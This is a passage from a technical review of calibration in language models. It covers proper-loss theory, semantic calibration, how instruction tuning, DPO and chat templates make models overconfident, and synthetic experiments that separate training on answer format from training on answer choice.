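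This is 0.673 at $q = 0.6$, 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.693 at $q = 0.5$. Exaggeration and timidity both cost something.

The argument is incomplete because it assumes a model that has reached the lowest possible loss. Real models fall short of this, and their errors could in principle ruin their calibration. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) replaced this assumption with a much weaker one, local optimality, which means that no simple correction applied to a model's finished predictions would reduce the loss by much. They proved that a locally optimal model is close to calibrated, and that a nearly calibrated model is nearly locally optimal. Such a model can still lack a great deal of knowledge, as long as its probabilities reflect the resulting uncertainty.

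Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a simple correction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Let $A$ be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability, $\hat{p}(A)$ the total probability the model gives to the set, and $p(A)$ the set's true share of the training distribution. If we multiply the model's probabilities for these texts by a factor $s$ and rescale all probabilities to sum to one, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$ at $s = 1$. If training has reached a point where this adjustment cannot lower the loss further, the derivative is zero, so $\hat{p}(A) = p(A)$.

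This property is weaker than a low ECE because it compares only one pair of numbers. A model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it. Kalai et al. use the property to show that a calibrated base model has to make errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

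### Grouping replies by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from single tokens to whole replies in free text. They start with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $z$ and returns one of $K$ classes. For questions with short answers, $B$ might put "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" in one class and every reply that names Rome in another. The model's probability for class $k$ is the sum over all replies in it:

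$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The semantic confidence is the probability of the largest class. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% semantic confidence, the largest class is the right answer 70% of the time.

The sum removes format uncertainty. If one sorts the replies by format before adding them up, the same probability becomes

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_F p(F \mid x)\,p(k \mid x, F)$$

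In the earlier example of Saturn's largest moon, the semantic confidence is the total for Titan, 0.60, no matter how the model divides its replies between the two forms.

Semantic calibration nevertheless differs from the property in Assumption 4.1, because it concerns an average over all the formats a model uses, whereas the assumption concerns only the direct letter. If a model prefers A after a bracket and B in a sentence, the average could be calibrated while the bracketed answer is not, or the other way round. The two properties coincide when the prompt allows only one format, and Nakkiran et al. treat multiple choice as a special case of their results.

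### Why miscalibration leaves the loss too high

Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. One could lower its loss by scaling down every reply in its most probable class by the same factor, so that the class total falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and scaling up all other replies in proportion. By the figures above, this lowers the loss by 0.696 − 0.673 = 0.023 per question. The relative probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" stay the same, so the correction changes the model's confidence without changing its style.

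Nakkiran et al. define a family of such adjustments. Let $c$ be the semantic confidence on a question, and let $\tau$ be any function that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. The adjusted model multiplies the probability of every reply in the top class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales all replies to sum to one. Changing the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 takes a multiplier of 0.64. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment in the family lowers its expected loss, and prove that this is equivalent to perfect calibration.

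The core of the proof is short. Let $o$ be 1 if the right answer is in the top class and 0 if not, and apply a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the adjustment. Up to a constant, the expected loss is

$$L(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\varepsilon\tau(c)}\bigr) - \varepsilon\,\tau(c)\,o\right]$$

and its slope at zero is

$$L'(0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tau(c)\,(c - o)\right]$$

If confidence and accuracy differ at some level of confidence, a $\tau$ that acts only at that level gives a nonzero slope, and a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. If they agree at every level, the slope is zero for every $\tau$, and because the loss is convex in $\varepsilon$, no step of any size lowers it.

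A more general version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated. For cross-entropy, it implies that the best adjustment lowers the loss by at least twice the square of the calibration error. An error of 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the loss per question, but an error of 0.02 may add as little as 0.0008. Pretraining should therefore remove large miscalibration much more reliably than small miscalibration, because small calibration errors hardly affect the loss.

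The theorem holds for every collapsing function, including ones unrelated to meaning. For example, if replies are grouped by whether their number of letters is even, calibration over those groups is still equivalent to local optimality for the matching adjustments. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why models should be calibrated about meaning in particular, because that depends on which adjustments a model can learn.

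### Predicting the answer before writing it

A language model can only shift probability away from an answer by changing its next-token probabilities, starting with the first. Nakkiran et al. worked out what the change has to be. If $z_i$ is the next token and $z_{<i}$ the reply so far, the adjusted model satisfies

$$\tilde{p}(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

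where $g_i$ is the probability that the reply will end up in the top class if it continues with $z_i$.

Take the question about Australia's capital, now without options. Suppose the model has 70% semantic confidence in Canberra and needs to come down to 60%:

| First word | Probability | Chance that the reply names Canberra | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
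| The | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The multiplier for "The" depends on how often sentences that start with it go on to name Canberra. The model also needs its overall confidence $c$ to determine whether the question calls for a correction. Both must be available before the model writes anything. Neither requires the right answer, since they describe only what the model is likely to write.

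Nakkiran et al. therefore expect a base model to be semantically calibrated when it can easily predict its own distribution over answers from the question alone. Their argument has three links, and only the last has a full proof:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own answers, it can easily learn the adjustments. | Proved in a weaker form: a small circuit can compute the adjustments from such predictions. Whether training would find that circuit is open. |
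| If the adjustments are easy to learn, pretraining has already made all those that lower the loss. | An assumption, with partial support from a theorem about training slightly larger networks. |
| If no adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated, and vice versa. | Proved. |

The second link is an assumption about how developers train their models. Nakkiran et al. argue that this assumption is reasonable for language models because their developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate and often continue training after the test loss has begun to increase. This would explain why some image classifiers are severely overconfident even though they are also trained with a proper loss.

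When a multiple-choice prompt ends in a bracket, the answer is the next token, so the model's distribution over answers is its next-token distribution. The first link is therefore hardly a restriction, which makes Assumption 4.1 plausible for questions that resemble the training text. The argument needs only enough in-context examples to fix the format.

### Tests on open models

Nakkiran et al. ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets of open-ended questions. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics word problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics problems, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. Every prompt included five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer.

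For each question they sampled 50 replies and grouped them by meaning. They used simple text rules to match short mathematical answers and a separate language model to extract and match the others. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the semantic confidence. Fifty samples give only a rough estimate of this share, with a standard error of about 0.07 when the true share is 0.6. With up to 10,000 questions per dataset, much of this noise averages out, but it still blurs the comparison between confidence and accuracy at any given level of confidence. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

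Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all cases. The results for three Qwen3 base models on OpenMathInstruct-2 are typical of the pattern:

| Base model | Phrase | Sentence | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

The solved examples for the sentence style varied in structure so that the models would vary their phrasing. This made little difference to calibration, which is good evidence that varied phrasing does no harm once replies with the same meaning are counted together.

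Model size made no clear difference either, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath et al. had found that larger models were better calibrated with lettered options. The results may differ because a small model can have a reasonable idea of the answer but be poor at matching it to the right letter, a skill that free-text answers do not require.

Nakkiran et al. tested the condition about prediction directly with LoRA, which trains a small add-on while the original model stays frozen. The add-on learned to state immediately, from the question alone, the answer that the original model would eventually give, right or wrong. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three styles on GSM8K, they compared the original model's calibration error with how closely the add-on matched the original's answer distribution. Calibration was good where the match was close.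 Measuring the match needs no answer key, so in principle one could use it to predict calibration on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

The probe is less conclusive than the main experiment. It has only fifteen data points, all from one model family and one dataset, and the five reasoning-style points make up most of those with a poor match. Reasoning could harm calibration in some other way and produce the same correlation. The best evidence against this is that the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had both a poor match and a high calibration error when it wrote plain sentences.

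Many tuned models were miscalibrated, typically towards overconfidence. Most had gone through several kinds of training, so it is hard to tell which kind was responsible. Nakkiran et al. therefore compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This agrees with the theory, which covers SFT because its loss is cross-entropy but gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO. However, the comparison covers only one model lineage. In the abstract of the later conference version, Nakkiran et al. blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general for breaking calibration, whereas in the first version they named reinforcement learning.

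### Reasoning and unfamiliar questions

The errors of 0.2 and more in the last column of the table are expected under the theory. A model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard mathematical problem before working through the steps, so it has no basis for adjusting its first tokens. The same models were well calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately.

The base models were underconfident after reasoning, whereas the earlier finding was that reasoning makes models too sure of their choice. The findings differ because the earlier one measured a letter's probability after a single line of reasoning, while semantic confidence is the share of 50 separate attempts that reach the same answer, so it includes the uncertainty over which line of reasoning the model would write. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead. If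 30 of 50 attempts agree on an answer, the confidence is 0.6, and if such answers are right nearly every time, the model is underconfident by almost 0.4. Tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

The theorem implies calibration only on the distribution for which the model is locally loss-optimal, and nobody pretrains a model on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran et al. assume that pretraining text is broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. To be calibrated on several datasets at once, the model must also be able to tell them apart, which is easy when one contains trivia and another word problems. An unusual prompt or an artificial kind of question may fall outside what pretraining covers. This could explain the trouble with "none of the above", although nobody has tested that explanation.

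Nakkiran et al. would not be surprised to see miscalibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. A model trained on human writing may repeat a popular error with a confidence that matches the error's popularity. Yet Kadavath et al. found their large models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the options with letters. Listing the true answer next to the popular one may have been enough to correct the probabilities. If so, a model that is calibrated on lettered questions may still be miscalibrated when it has to produce the answer itself.

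## What changes between a base model and its tuned version

When OpenAI presented GPT-4 in March 2023, it published two calibration plots for a subset of MMLU, one from before tuning and one from after. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. The tuned model's ECE was 0.074, although OpenAI reported that the same tuning had made the model more factual. The plots count each of the four options as a separate prediction, which makes the tuned model's miscalibration look milder. For a model that always puts all its probability on one option, this method gives half the ECE that counting only the top answers would give.

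OpenAI did not release the training data or any version of the model between the two plotted, so outsiders could not trace the change. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did the tuning themselves in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained LLaMA 7B for three epochs (passes through the data) on one of two sets of instructions and responses: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They cut both sets to the same size and tested calibration on MMLU, on ordinary text and on names in Wikipedia articles.

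Tuning generally worsened calibration on all three tests, and longer tuning worsened it further. Tuning on Alpaca did the most harm. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca lacks variety, since its responses cluster more tightly by meaning than those in OpenAssistant, but they describe this explanation as mostly intuition. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA after one epoch and deteriorated only later. Zhu and colleagues think learning to follow instructions may have helped it. That would fit a model that learns the reply format first and then becomes overconfident, although each prompt already contained five solved examples, which should have shown most of the format.

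Their result for RLHF is harder to interpret. Applying PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to the model tuned on Alpaca did not make calibration significantly worse. But to save computing power, they trained only a small LoRA add-on at this stage. In their instruction-tuning runs, LoRA had nearly stopped calibration from deteriorating, with changes of often only about 0.001 between epochs. The stable calibration after RLHF may therefore be due more to LoRA than to RLHF itself.

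### In-context examples repair base models but not tuned ones

He et al. compared released models on a larger scale. The base models were Llama and Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tuned models were Vicuna, trained with SFT on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, and Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with both SFT and RLHF. The seven tasks were MMLU, two tests of common sense (HellaSwag and OpenbookQA), TruthfulQA, LogiQA, toxic comment detection and film review classification. Each model answered with no in-context examples and with five, and with the choice formats "A" and "(A)".

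Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model when averaged over tasks and formats. As the models grew, the difference in accuracy between base and tuned versions shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained. Vicuna became overconfident without any preference optimisation.

Five in-context examples settled the answer format for the base models, which brought their confidence close to their accuracy. The tuned models already preferred to answer with a letter, and they were overconfident in both formats, with and without examples. Examples could still change how they opened a reply, but this barely affected their calibration. If format had caused the overconfidence, changing it should have helped. He et al. conclude that tuning damages the model's distribution over answers in a way that examples in the prompt cannot undo.

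The loss of calibration also varies widely between subjects. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, the ECE was 5.1 percentage points on high-school government and politics, 31.3 on professional law and 37.3 on moral scenarios. A model that is highly confident on almost every subject would produce this pattern, because its calibration error would be largest where its accuracy is lowest.

More recent models behave similarly. *DiCal* (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with several tuned versions on MMLU. The base model was well calibrated, and the tuned versions were significantly overconfident.

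### When tuning appears to improve calibration

On some tasks in the survey by He and colleagues, the tuned model had a lower ECE than its base model because the base model was very underconfident without examples in the prompt. Adding examples could remove this advantage, for instance on HellaSwag.

The earlier example about Saturn's largest moon shows how this can happen. The base model opened with the bracket 30% of the time, or 95% with in-context examples, and answered 60% of questions correctly. Suppose tuning teaches it to open with the bracket every time and raises the probability of its preferred letter from 0.6 to 0.9.

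| | Raw confidence, base | Gap to accuracy | Raw confidence, tuned | Gap to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.42 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Five examples | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.03 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.30 |

In the first row, tuning seems to have improved calibration because the better format outweighs the damage to the answers. The second row shows only the damage.

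*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 open models could sort messages by what the sender wants. Among eight pairs of base and tuned models, tuning made calibration worse in five and better in three. It roughly halved the ECE of Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.220, and reduced that of Qwen2.5 7B by a similar proportion. These improvements may reflect the base models' uncertainty about the answer format. That uncertainty could easily look like a lack of confidence in the answer, because the models saw no examples of the format and the study used an approximate measure of confidence for free text. The study did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so the improvement might be real for this kind of task.

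*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) controlled the format more tightly in tests of 15 pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families. Every prompt contained two solved examples, and the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply so that its next token should belong to the answer. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, tuning made calibration significantly worse by many of their measures.

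One of these measures, the probability of the top letter among the listed options, is close to the normalised confidence described earlier. By this measure, most models were well calibrated, but the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral were very badly calibrated. Tuning evidently harms calibration more in some model families than in others. The other models' low calibration errors may be partly due to easy questions, since a model that is right 90% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than ten percentage points on average.

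When the same questions had no listed options, some measures improved after tuning. This is weak evidence that tuning helps, because most of the open-ended measures were not probabilities of an answer. Many were average entropies, which Moore and colleagues treated as the opposite of confidence. Low entropy suggests a confident model, but there is no reason to expect one minus the entropy to equal the share of right answers.

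### Following confidence through the stages of training

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model doesn't show when changes occurred during tuning. He et al. therefore also examined two projects that had released their intermediate models. AlpacaFarm started from Llama 7B and applied SFT and then PPO. Zephyr started from Mistral 7B and applied SFT and then DPO. They tested the models on MMLU without in-context examples, with a bracket before the answer letter so that the confidence reflected the answer.

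In AlpacaFarm, confidence rose during SFT and again during PPO. In Zephyr, it stayed the same during SFT and then rose sharply during DPO. Of the tuned models in this part of the research, only the SFT version of Mistral kept its base model's calibration.

Like DPO, SFT can harm calibration, as AlpacaFarm and Vicuna both show. AlpacaFarm and Zephyr differed in their base models and SFT data as well as their training methods. AlpacaFarm's data came from the same kind of automatic generation as Alpaca, the dataset that did the most harm in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, while Zephyr's SFT stage used UltraChat. Any of these differences could explain why SFT raised confidence in AlpacaFarm but not in Zephyr.

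The evidence that DPO harms calibration is more consistent. Nakkiran and colleagues also found this harm when they measured confidence by grouping free-text replies, so the result does not depend on lettered answers. But their models also came from the Zephyr project, so the agreement gives little evidence about whether other models would respond to DPO in the same way.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) removed one of these confounds by training separate copies of Qwen3 4B Instruct on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The SFT copy had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, and the paper recommends SFT where reliable confidence matters. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose.

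The experiment is a fairer comparison of methods than the one between AlpacaFarm and Zephyr, but it doesn't show how SFT affects a calibrated base model. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT was repairing its calibration. The training data also covered the seven test benchmarks and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, whereas chat models are usually tested on MMLU after tuning on conversations that have little to do with it.

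### The chat template

People normally use a tuned model through a chat template. Researchers often test base models with plain text and tuned models with the template, so the models they compare differ in both weights and prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of the two in June 2026 by testing the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its template. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

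On average over the six pairs, tuning alone added 13.1 percentage points to the ECE on MMLU, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 points. Two of the pairs show how much the balance varies (all figures in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets):

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 (62.8) | 11.8 (68.8) | 16.7 (69.1) |
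| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 (49.5) | 38.4 (57.0) | 42.1 (58.1) |

The template's effect ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, where it did about as much harm as the tuning. For Gemma 3 4B, almost all of the harm came from tuning, and this model raises tuning's average effect considerably. Without it, tuning adds 9.3 points on average.

A tuned model is trained to reply inside a template, so the plain prompt is unusual for it. Restoring the template made calibration slightly worse in all six cases. It should have improved calibration if the unusual prompt had caused the miscalibration, so this is good evidence that most of the miscalibration comes from the model's weights.

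The exact size of the template's effect is less certain. The prompts differed in wording as well as markers: the plain one introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the other told the model to answer the question. The test also seems to have been small. Of the 18 accuracies the paper lists for this experiment, 15 correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 285, which would be five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With 285 questions, chance can easily move an accuracy by two or three points. Chance also tends to inflate the ECE of a well-calibrated model, because the accuracy in a small bin rarely equals the confidence. Neither problem could account for the 32 points that tuning added to Gemma 3 4B, but measuring an effect of 2.7 points reliably would take a larger test.

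The paper describes an ECE over all four options, but the numbers look like those for top answers only. Gemma 3 4B was right 58.1% of the time with the template. If it had been completely certain of every answer, its ECE would have been 41.9 points for top answers and half that over all options. The reported figure is 42.1, so the model must have been almost completely certain of nearly every answer, and the results are probably comparable with those of He and colleagues after all.

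In 2023, He et al. tested a chat template on Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. With five in-context examples, accuracy and ECE were similar with and without the template. Without examples, the template considerably changed the models' preferred format, and their calibration was worse. Sanz-Guerrero et al. used no examples, so the two studies are compatible. The template may harm calibration mainly when nothing else in the prompt shows the model how to reply. Even with examples, calibration was only as good as with the plain prompt, and the tuned models were still overconfident.

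### The same answer from the assistant and from the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the template also affects confidence by marking some text as the model's own. They showed tuned models a question with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be right, and repeated this for all four options of every question.

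They obtained confidence in three ways: from the probability of the token "true" after asking whether the answer was correct, from a stated percentage, and from a choice of seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The table gives the average increase over six models when the answer appeared as the assistant's instead of the user's, in percentage points:

| Method | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
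|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 |

The differences went in the same direction for every model, although some were small. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, raised its stated percentage by only 1.5 points. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, also became more confident, by 7.6 to 22.2 points. The open models did too on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options.

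The models' judgements were also inconsistent. Only one of four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 135% to 243% when the user gave the answers and 198% to 315% when the assistant did. Attributing the answer to the user therefore reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

These results are surprising because tuned models tend to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy, which should make them more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats an answer in its own message as one it must have had good reason to give. Experiments have not yet tested this explanation directly, and differences between the prompts could also explain the effect. When asking for a percentage or a phrase, the researchers wrote "your answer"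 in the assistant's version and "the answer" in the user's. The assistant's version also contained an extra turn of conversation. Either difference could affect the model's confidence even if it has no general trust in its own answers.

Ownership also seems unlikely to explain the 2.7 points that the template added in the earlier experiment. In that experiment, the researchers read the probabilities of the four letters before the model had given any answer, whereas in the ownership test the model already had an answer in its context. The later paper by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cites the ownership result as evidence that part of the miscalibration comes from the conversational format. The result supports this claim for confidence that a user asks for after receiving an answer, but the link to letter probabilities is still a conjecture.

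Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the tuned models' average ECE, measured by the probability of "true", from 0.288 to 0.190. The base models' average was 0.096, so about half of the original gap between tuned and base models remained.

### Why released models do not reveal the cause

The tuned models' overconfidence after an opening bracket concerns the answer rather than its format, but learning the format could still have caused it. Researchers can use the bracket to separate the two when they measure a model, but in training, learning either one changes the same weights. A model that learnt only to reply briefly and directly might therefore also become more certain of the letter it writes.

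Ordinary training data teach both things at once. In a preference pair, for example, the better response may be more accurate, clearer, more polite or better organised, and the loss rewards the whole response. He and colleagues found signs of this mixture in AlpacaFarm and Zephyr, where the probability of the bracket changed by varying amounts at each stage and confidence did not follow the same pattern. Because the changes happened together, one cannot tell from these models whether confidence would have risen if the format had stayed the same.

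Developers also choose which version of a model to release. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers select for accuracy and largely ignore calibration, and that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A released model's tendency to guess confidently could therefore come from this selection as well as from the training loss, and the model would look the same in either case.

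More comparisons of this kind would show how common overconfidence is, but not what causes it. Finding the cause requires training data in which the format varies while the answer stays fixed, or the reverse. Developers who want a useful assistant have little reason to produce such data.

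## The synthetic experiments that train format and choice separately

He et al. produced synthetic data for a task in which a model must find a named word in a list of options. They trained six versions of one small base model on this task, two on only the format of the reply, two on only the choice of answer, and two on both. They then tested all six on MMLU, so any change in calibration had to carry over from word matching to subjects such as law and medicine.

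### The word-matching task

The task comes from Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models answer multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and his co-authors wanted questions that require no facts, only the ability to find the right option and name its letter. One of them asks which option corresponds to "concent", a fragment of a word, and lists "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand". He et al. used English words instead. An item of this kind might look like this:

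```
Which of the following options corresponds to "harbour"?
(A) harbour
(B) lantern
(C) velvet
(D) pencil
Answer:
```

This is trivial for a person but not for every language model. Lieberum and colleagues tested Chinchilla models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, and only the largest did better than chance. The two smaller models had a loss of about 1.39, or log 4, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over four options. They evidently predicted that a letter would follow the bracket at the end of the prompt, but not which letter. They therefore had almost no format uncertainty and maximum answer uncertainty.

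Llama 7B, the base model in the experiments by He et al., answered 70.3% of the word-matching questions correctly without examples. It is a suitable subject because a short period of training can make it more reliable at a skill it already has, and its errors leave room for training on the choice of answer to have an effect. The questions' lack of factual content also helps, because learning to find "harbour" in a list teaches the model nothing about any MMLU subject. Training on history questions, by contrast, could change its confidence about history because it had learnt some history.

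Lieberum et al. provide some evidence on why such training could affect MMLU. They traced how Chinchilla 70B arrives at its answer letter on six MMLU subjects. Some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carry information from the right option to the end of the prompt. Others, which they call correct letter heads, find the matching letter and raise its logit. 45 components accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter, and largely the same components were responsible on the synthetic questions.

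If Llama 7B works in a similar way, word matching trains the last step of answering a question, which turns a judgement about the options into a letter. Strengthening this step does no harm when the judgement is nearly always right, but on MMLU it could turn a weak preference for one option into a high probability for its letter. This is a conjecture, because Lieberum and colleagues leave open whether other models use the same mechanism.

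### Training set-up

He et al. trained with LoRA at rank 8 for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 1. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. At rank 8, the first has eight columns and the second has eight rows. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the usual size in Llama 7B, LoRA trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

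With one item per step, each version was trained on only about 500 items, a tiny number compared with the data for a released assistant. LoRA limits the damage further, and in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues it nearly stopped calibration from deteriorating during instruction tuning. If a version of Llama 7B still becomes overconfident, the cause must be fairly strong. A version that stays calibrated is weaker evidence, because 500 gentle steps may have been too few to do harm. The comparison between schemes is therefore more informative than any single result.

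He et al. do not report the value of the DPO coefficient $\beta$, which makes the three DPO schemes harder to reproduce than the three SFT schemes.

### What each scheme trains

The prompt stops at "Answer:", so the model has to produce the bracket as well as the letter. For the item above, the six schemes are:

| Scheme | Training item | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-Format | "(A)" | The opening bracket |
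| SFT-Choice | "(A)" | The letter after the bracket |
| SFT-Mixed | "(A)" | The bracket and the letter |
| DPO-Format | "(A)" preferred to "It's (A)" | The opening, and the letter A after each opening |
| DPO-Choice | "(A)" preferred to "(B)" | The letters A and B after the bracket |
| DPO-Mixed | "(A)" preferred to "It's (B)" | The opening, and a different letter after each |

The three SFT schemes use the same response and differ only in which tokens count towards the loss. In SFT-Choice, for example, the model reads the bracket as part of the text before the letter, but training does not reward it for predicting the bracket. If the model gives the bracket a probability of 0.3 and then gives A a probability of 0.6, the losses are

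$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Format:}\quad & -\log 0.3 \approx 1.20 \\
\text{Choice:}\quad & -\log 0.6 \approx 0.51 \\
\text{Mixed:}\quad & -\log 0.3 - \log 0.6 \approx 1.71
\end{aligned}
$$

Standard DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, so tokens can't be left out in this way. The DPO schemes instead control how the two responses in a pair differ. In DPO-Format, the responses name the same option and differ only in format, while in DPO-Choice they have the same format and differ only in the option they name.

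### What cancels in the DPO loss

Holding one factor fixed in the data does not guarantee that it disappears from the loss. To see whether it does, write the change in a token's log-probability since the start of training as

$$\Delta(t \mid c) = \log p_\theta(t \mid x, c) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x, c)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the part of the reply already written and $t$ what comes next. Let $b$ stand for the opening bracket and $s$ for the opening "It's (". The closing bracket is almost certain in every reply, so the calculation can ignore it. The preference margin is the total change for the preferred response minus the total change for the rejected one.

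In DPO-Choice, both responses start with the same bracket after the same prompt:

$$m_{\text{Choice}} = \bigl[\Delta(b) + \Delta(\text{A} \mid b)\bigr] - \bigl[\Delta(b) + \Delta(\text{B} \mid b)\bigr] = \Delta(\text{A} \mid b) - \Delta(\text{B} \mid b)$$

The format term $\Delta(b)$ cancels exactly, whatever value it takes. The two remaining terms come from the same next-token distribution, so the denominators of their softmax cancel too. With $z$ for the logits after the bracket, this leaves

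$$m_{\text{Choice}} = (z_{\text{A}} - z_{\text{B}})_\theta - (z_{\text{A}} - z_{\text{B}})_{\text{ref}}$$

The only way to reduce the DPO-Choice loss is to widen the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong letter.

In DPO-Format, the letter is the same in both responses but follows different text:

$$m_{\text{Format}} = \underbrace{\Delta(b) - \Delta(s)}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{\Delta(\text{A} \mid b) - \Delta(\text{A} \mid s)}_{\text{letter}}$$

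The letter part is zero only if training changes the log-probability of A by the same amount after both openings. Otherwise the loss rewards the model for making A more probable after "(" and less probable after "It's (".

Suppose the model opens with the bracket 30% of the time and with "It's (" 70% of the time, and gives A a probability of 0.6 after either. If training changes only the probabilities of the openings, to 95% and 5%, the margin rises from 0 to 3.79. If it also raises the probability of A to 0.9 after the bracket and lowers it to 0.3 after "It's (", the margin rises to 4.89. With $\beta = 0.1$, this additional change lowers the loss from 0.52 to 0.48, so DPO-Format can reward greater confidence in the answer even though both responses give the same answer.

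How strong this effect is depends on how much of the network the two contexts share. If the same computation sets the logit of A in both, raising that logit helps with the first letter term and hurts with the second. The net effect on the margin is proportional to

$$\bigl[1 - p(\text{A} \mid b)\bigr] - \bigl[1 - p(\text{A} \mid s)\bigr] = p(\text{A} \mid s) - p(\text{A} \mid b)$$

This is zero if the model is equally sure of A in both formats. Otherwise, training pushes A up if the model is less sure of A after the bare bracket, and down if it is more sure.

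The DPO-Mixed margin has the same format part as the DPO-Format margin, plus a letter part of $\Delta(\text{A} \mid b) - \Delta(\text{B} \mid s)$. If the letter probabilities are the same after both openings, this letter part equals the whole DPO-Choice margin.

### Calibration on MMLU

The two Format versions stayed close to the base model with in-context examples, the condition in which base models are best calibrated. Format training therefore worked roughly like examples in the prompt, making the model open with a bracket while leaving its answer probabilities largely intact. The Choice and Mixed versions became overconfident, and DPO-Choice was the worst. Both training methods damaged calibration only when they taught the choice of answer.

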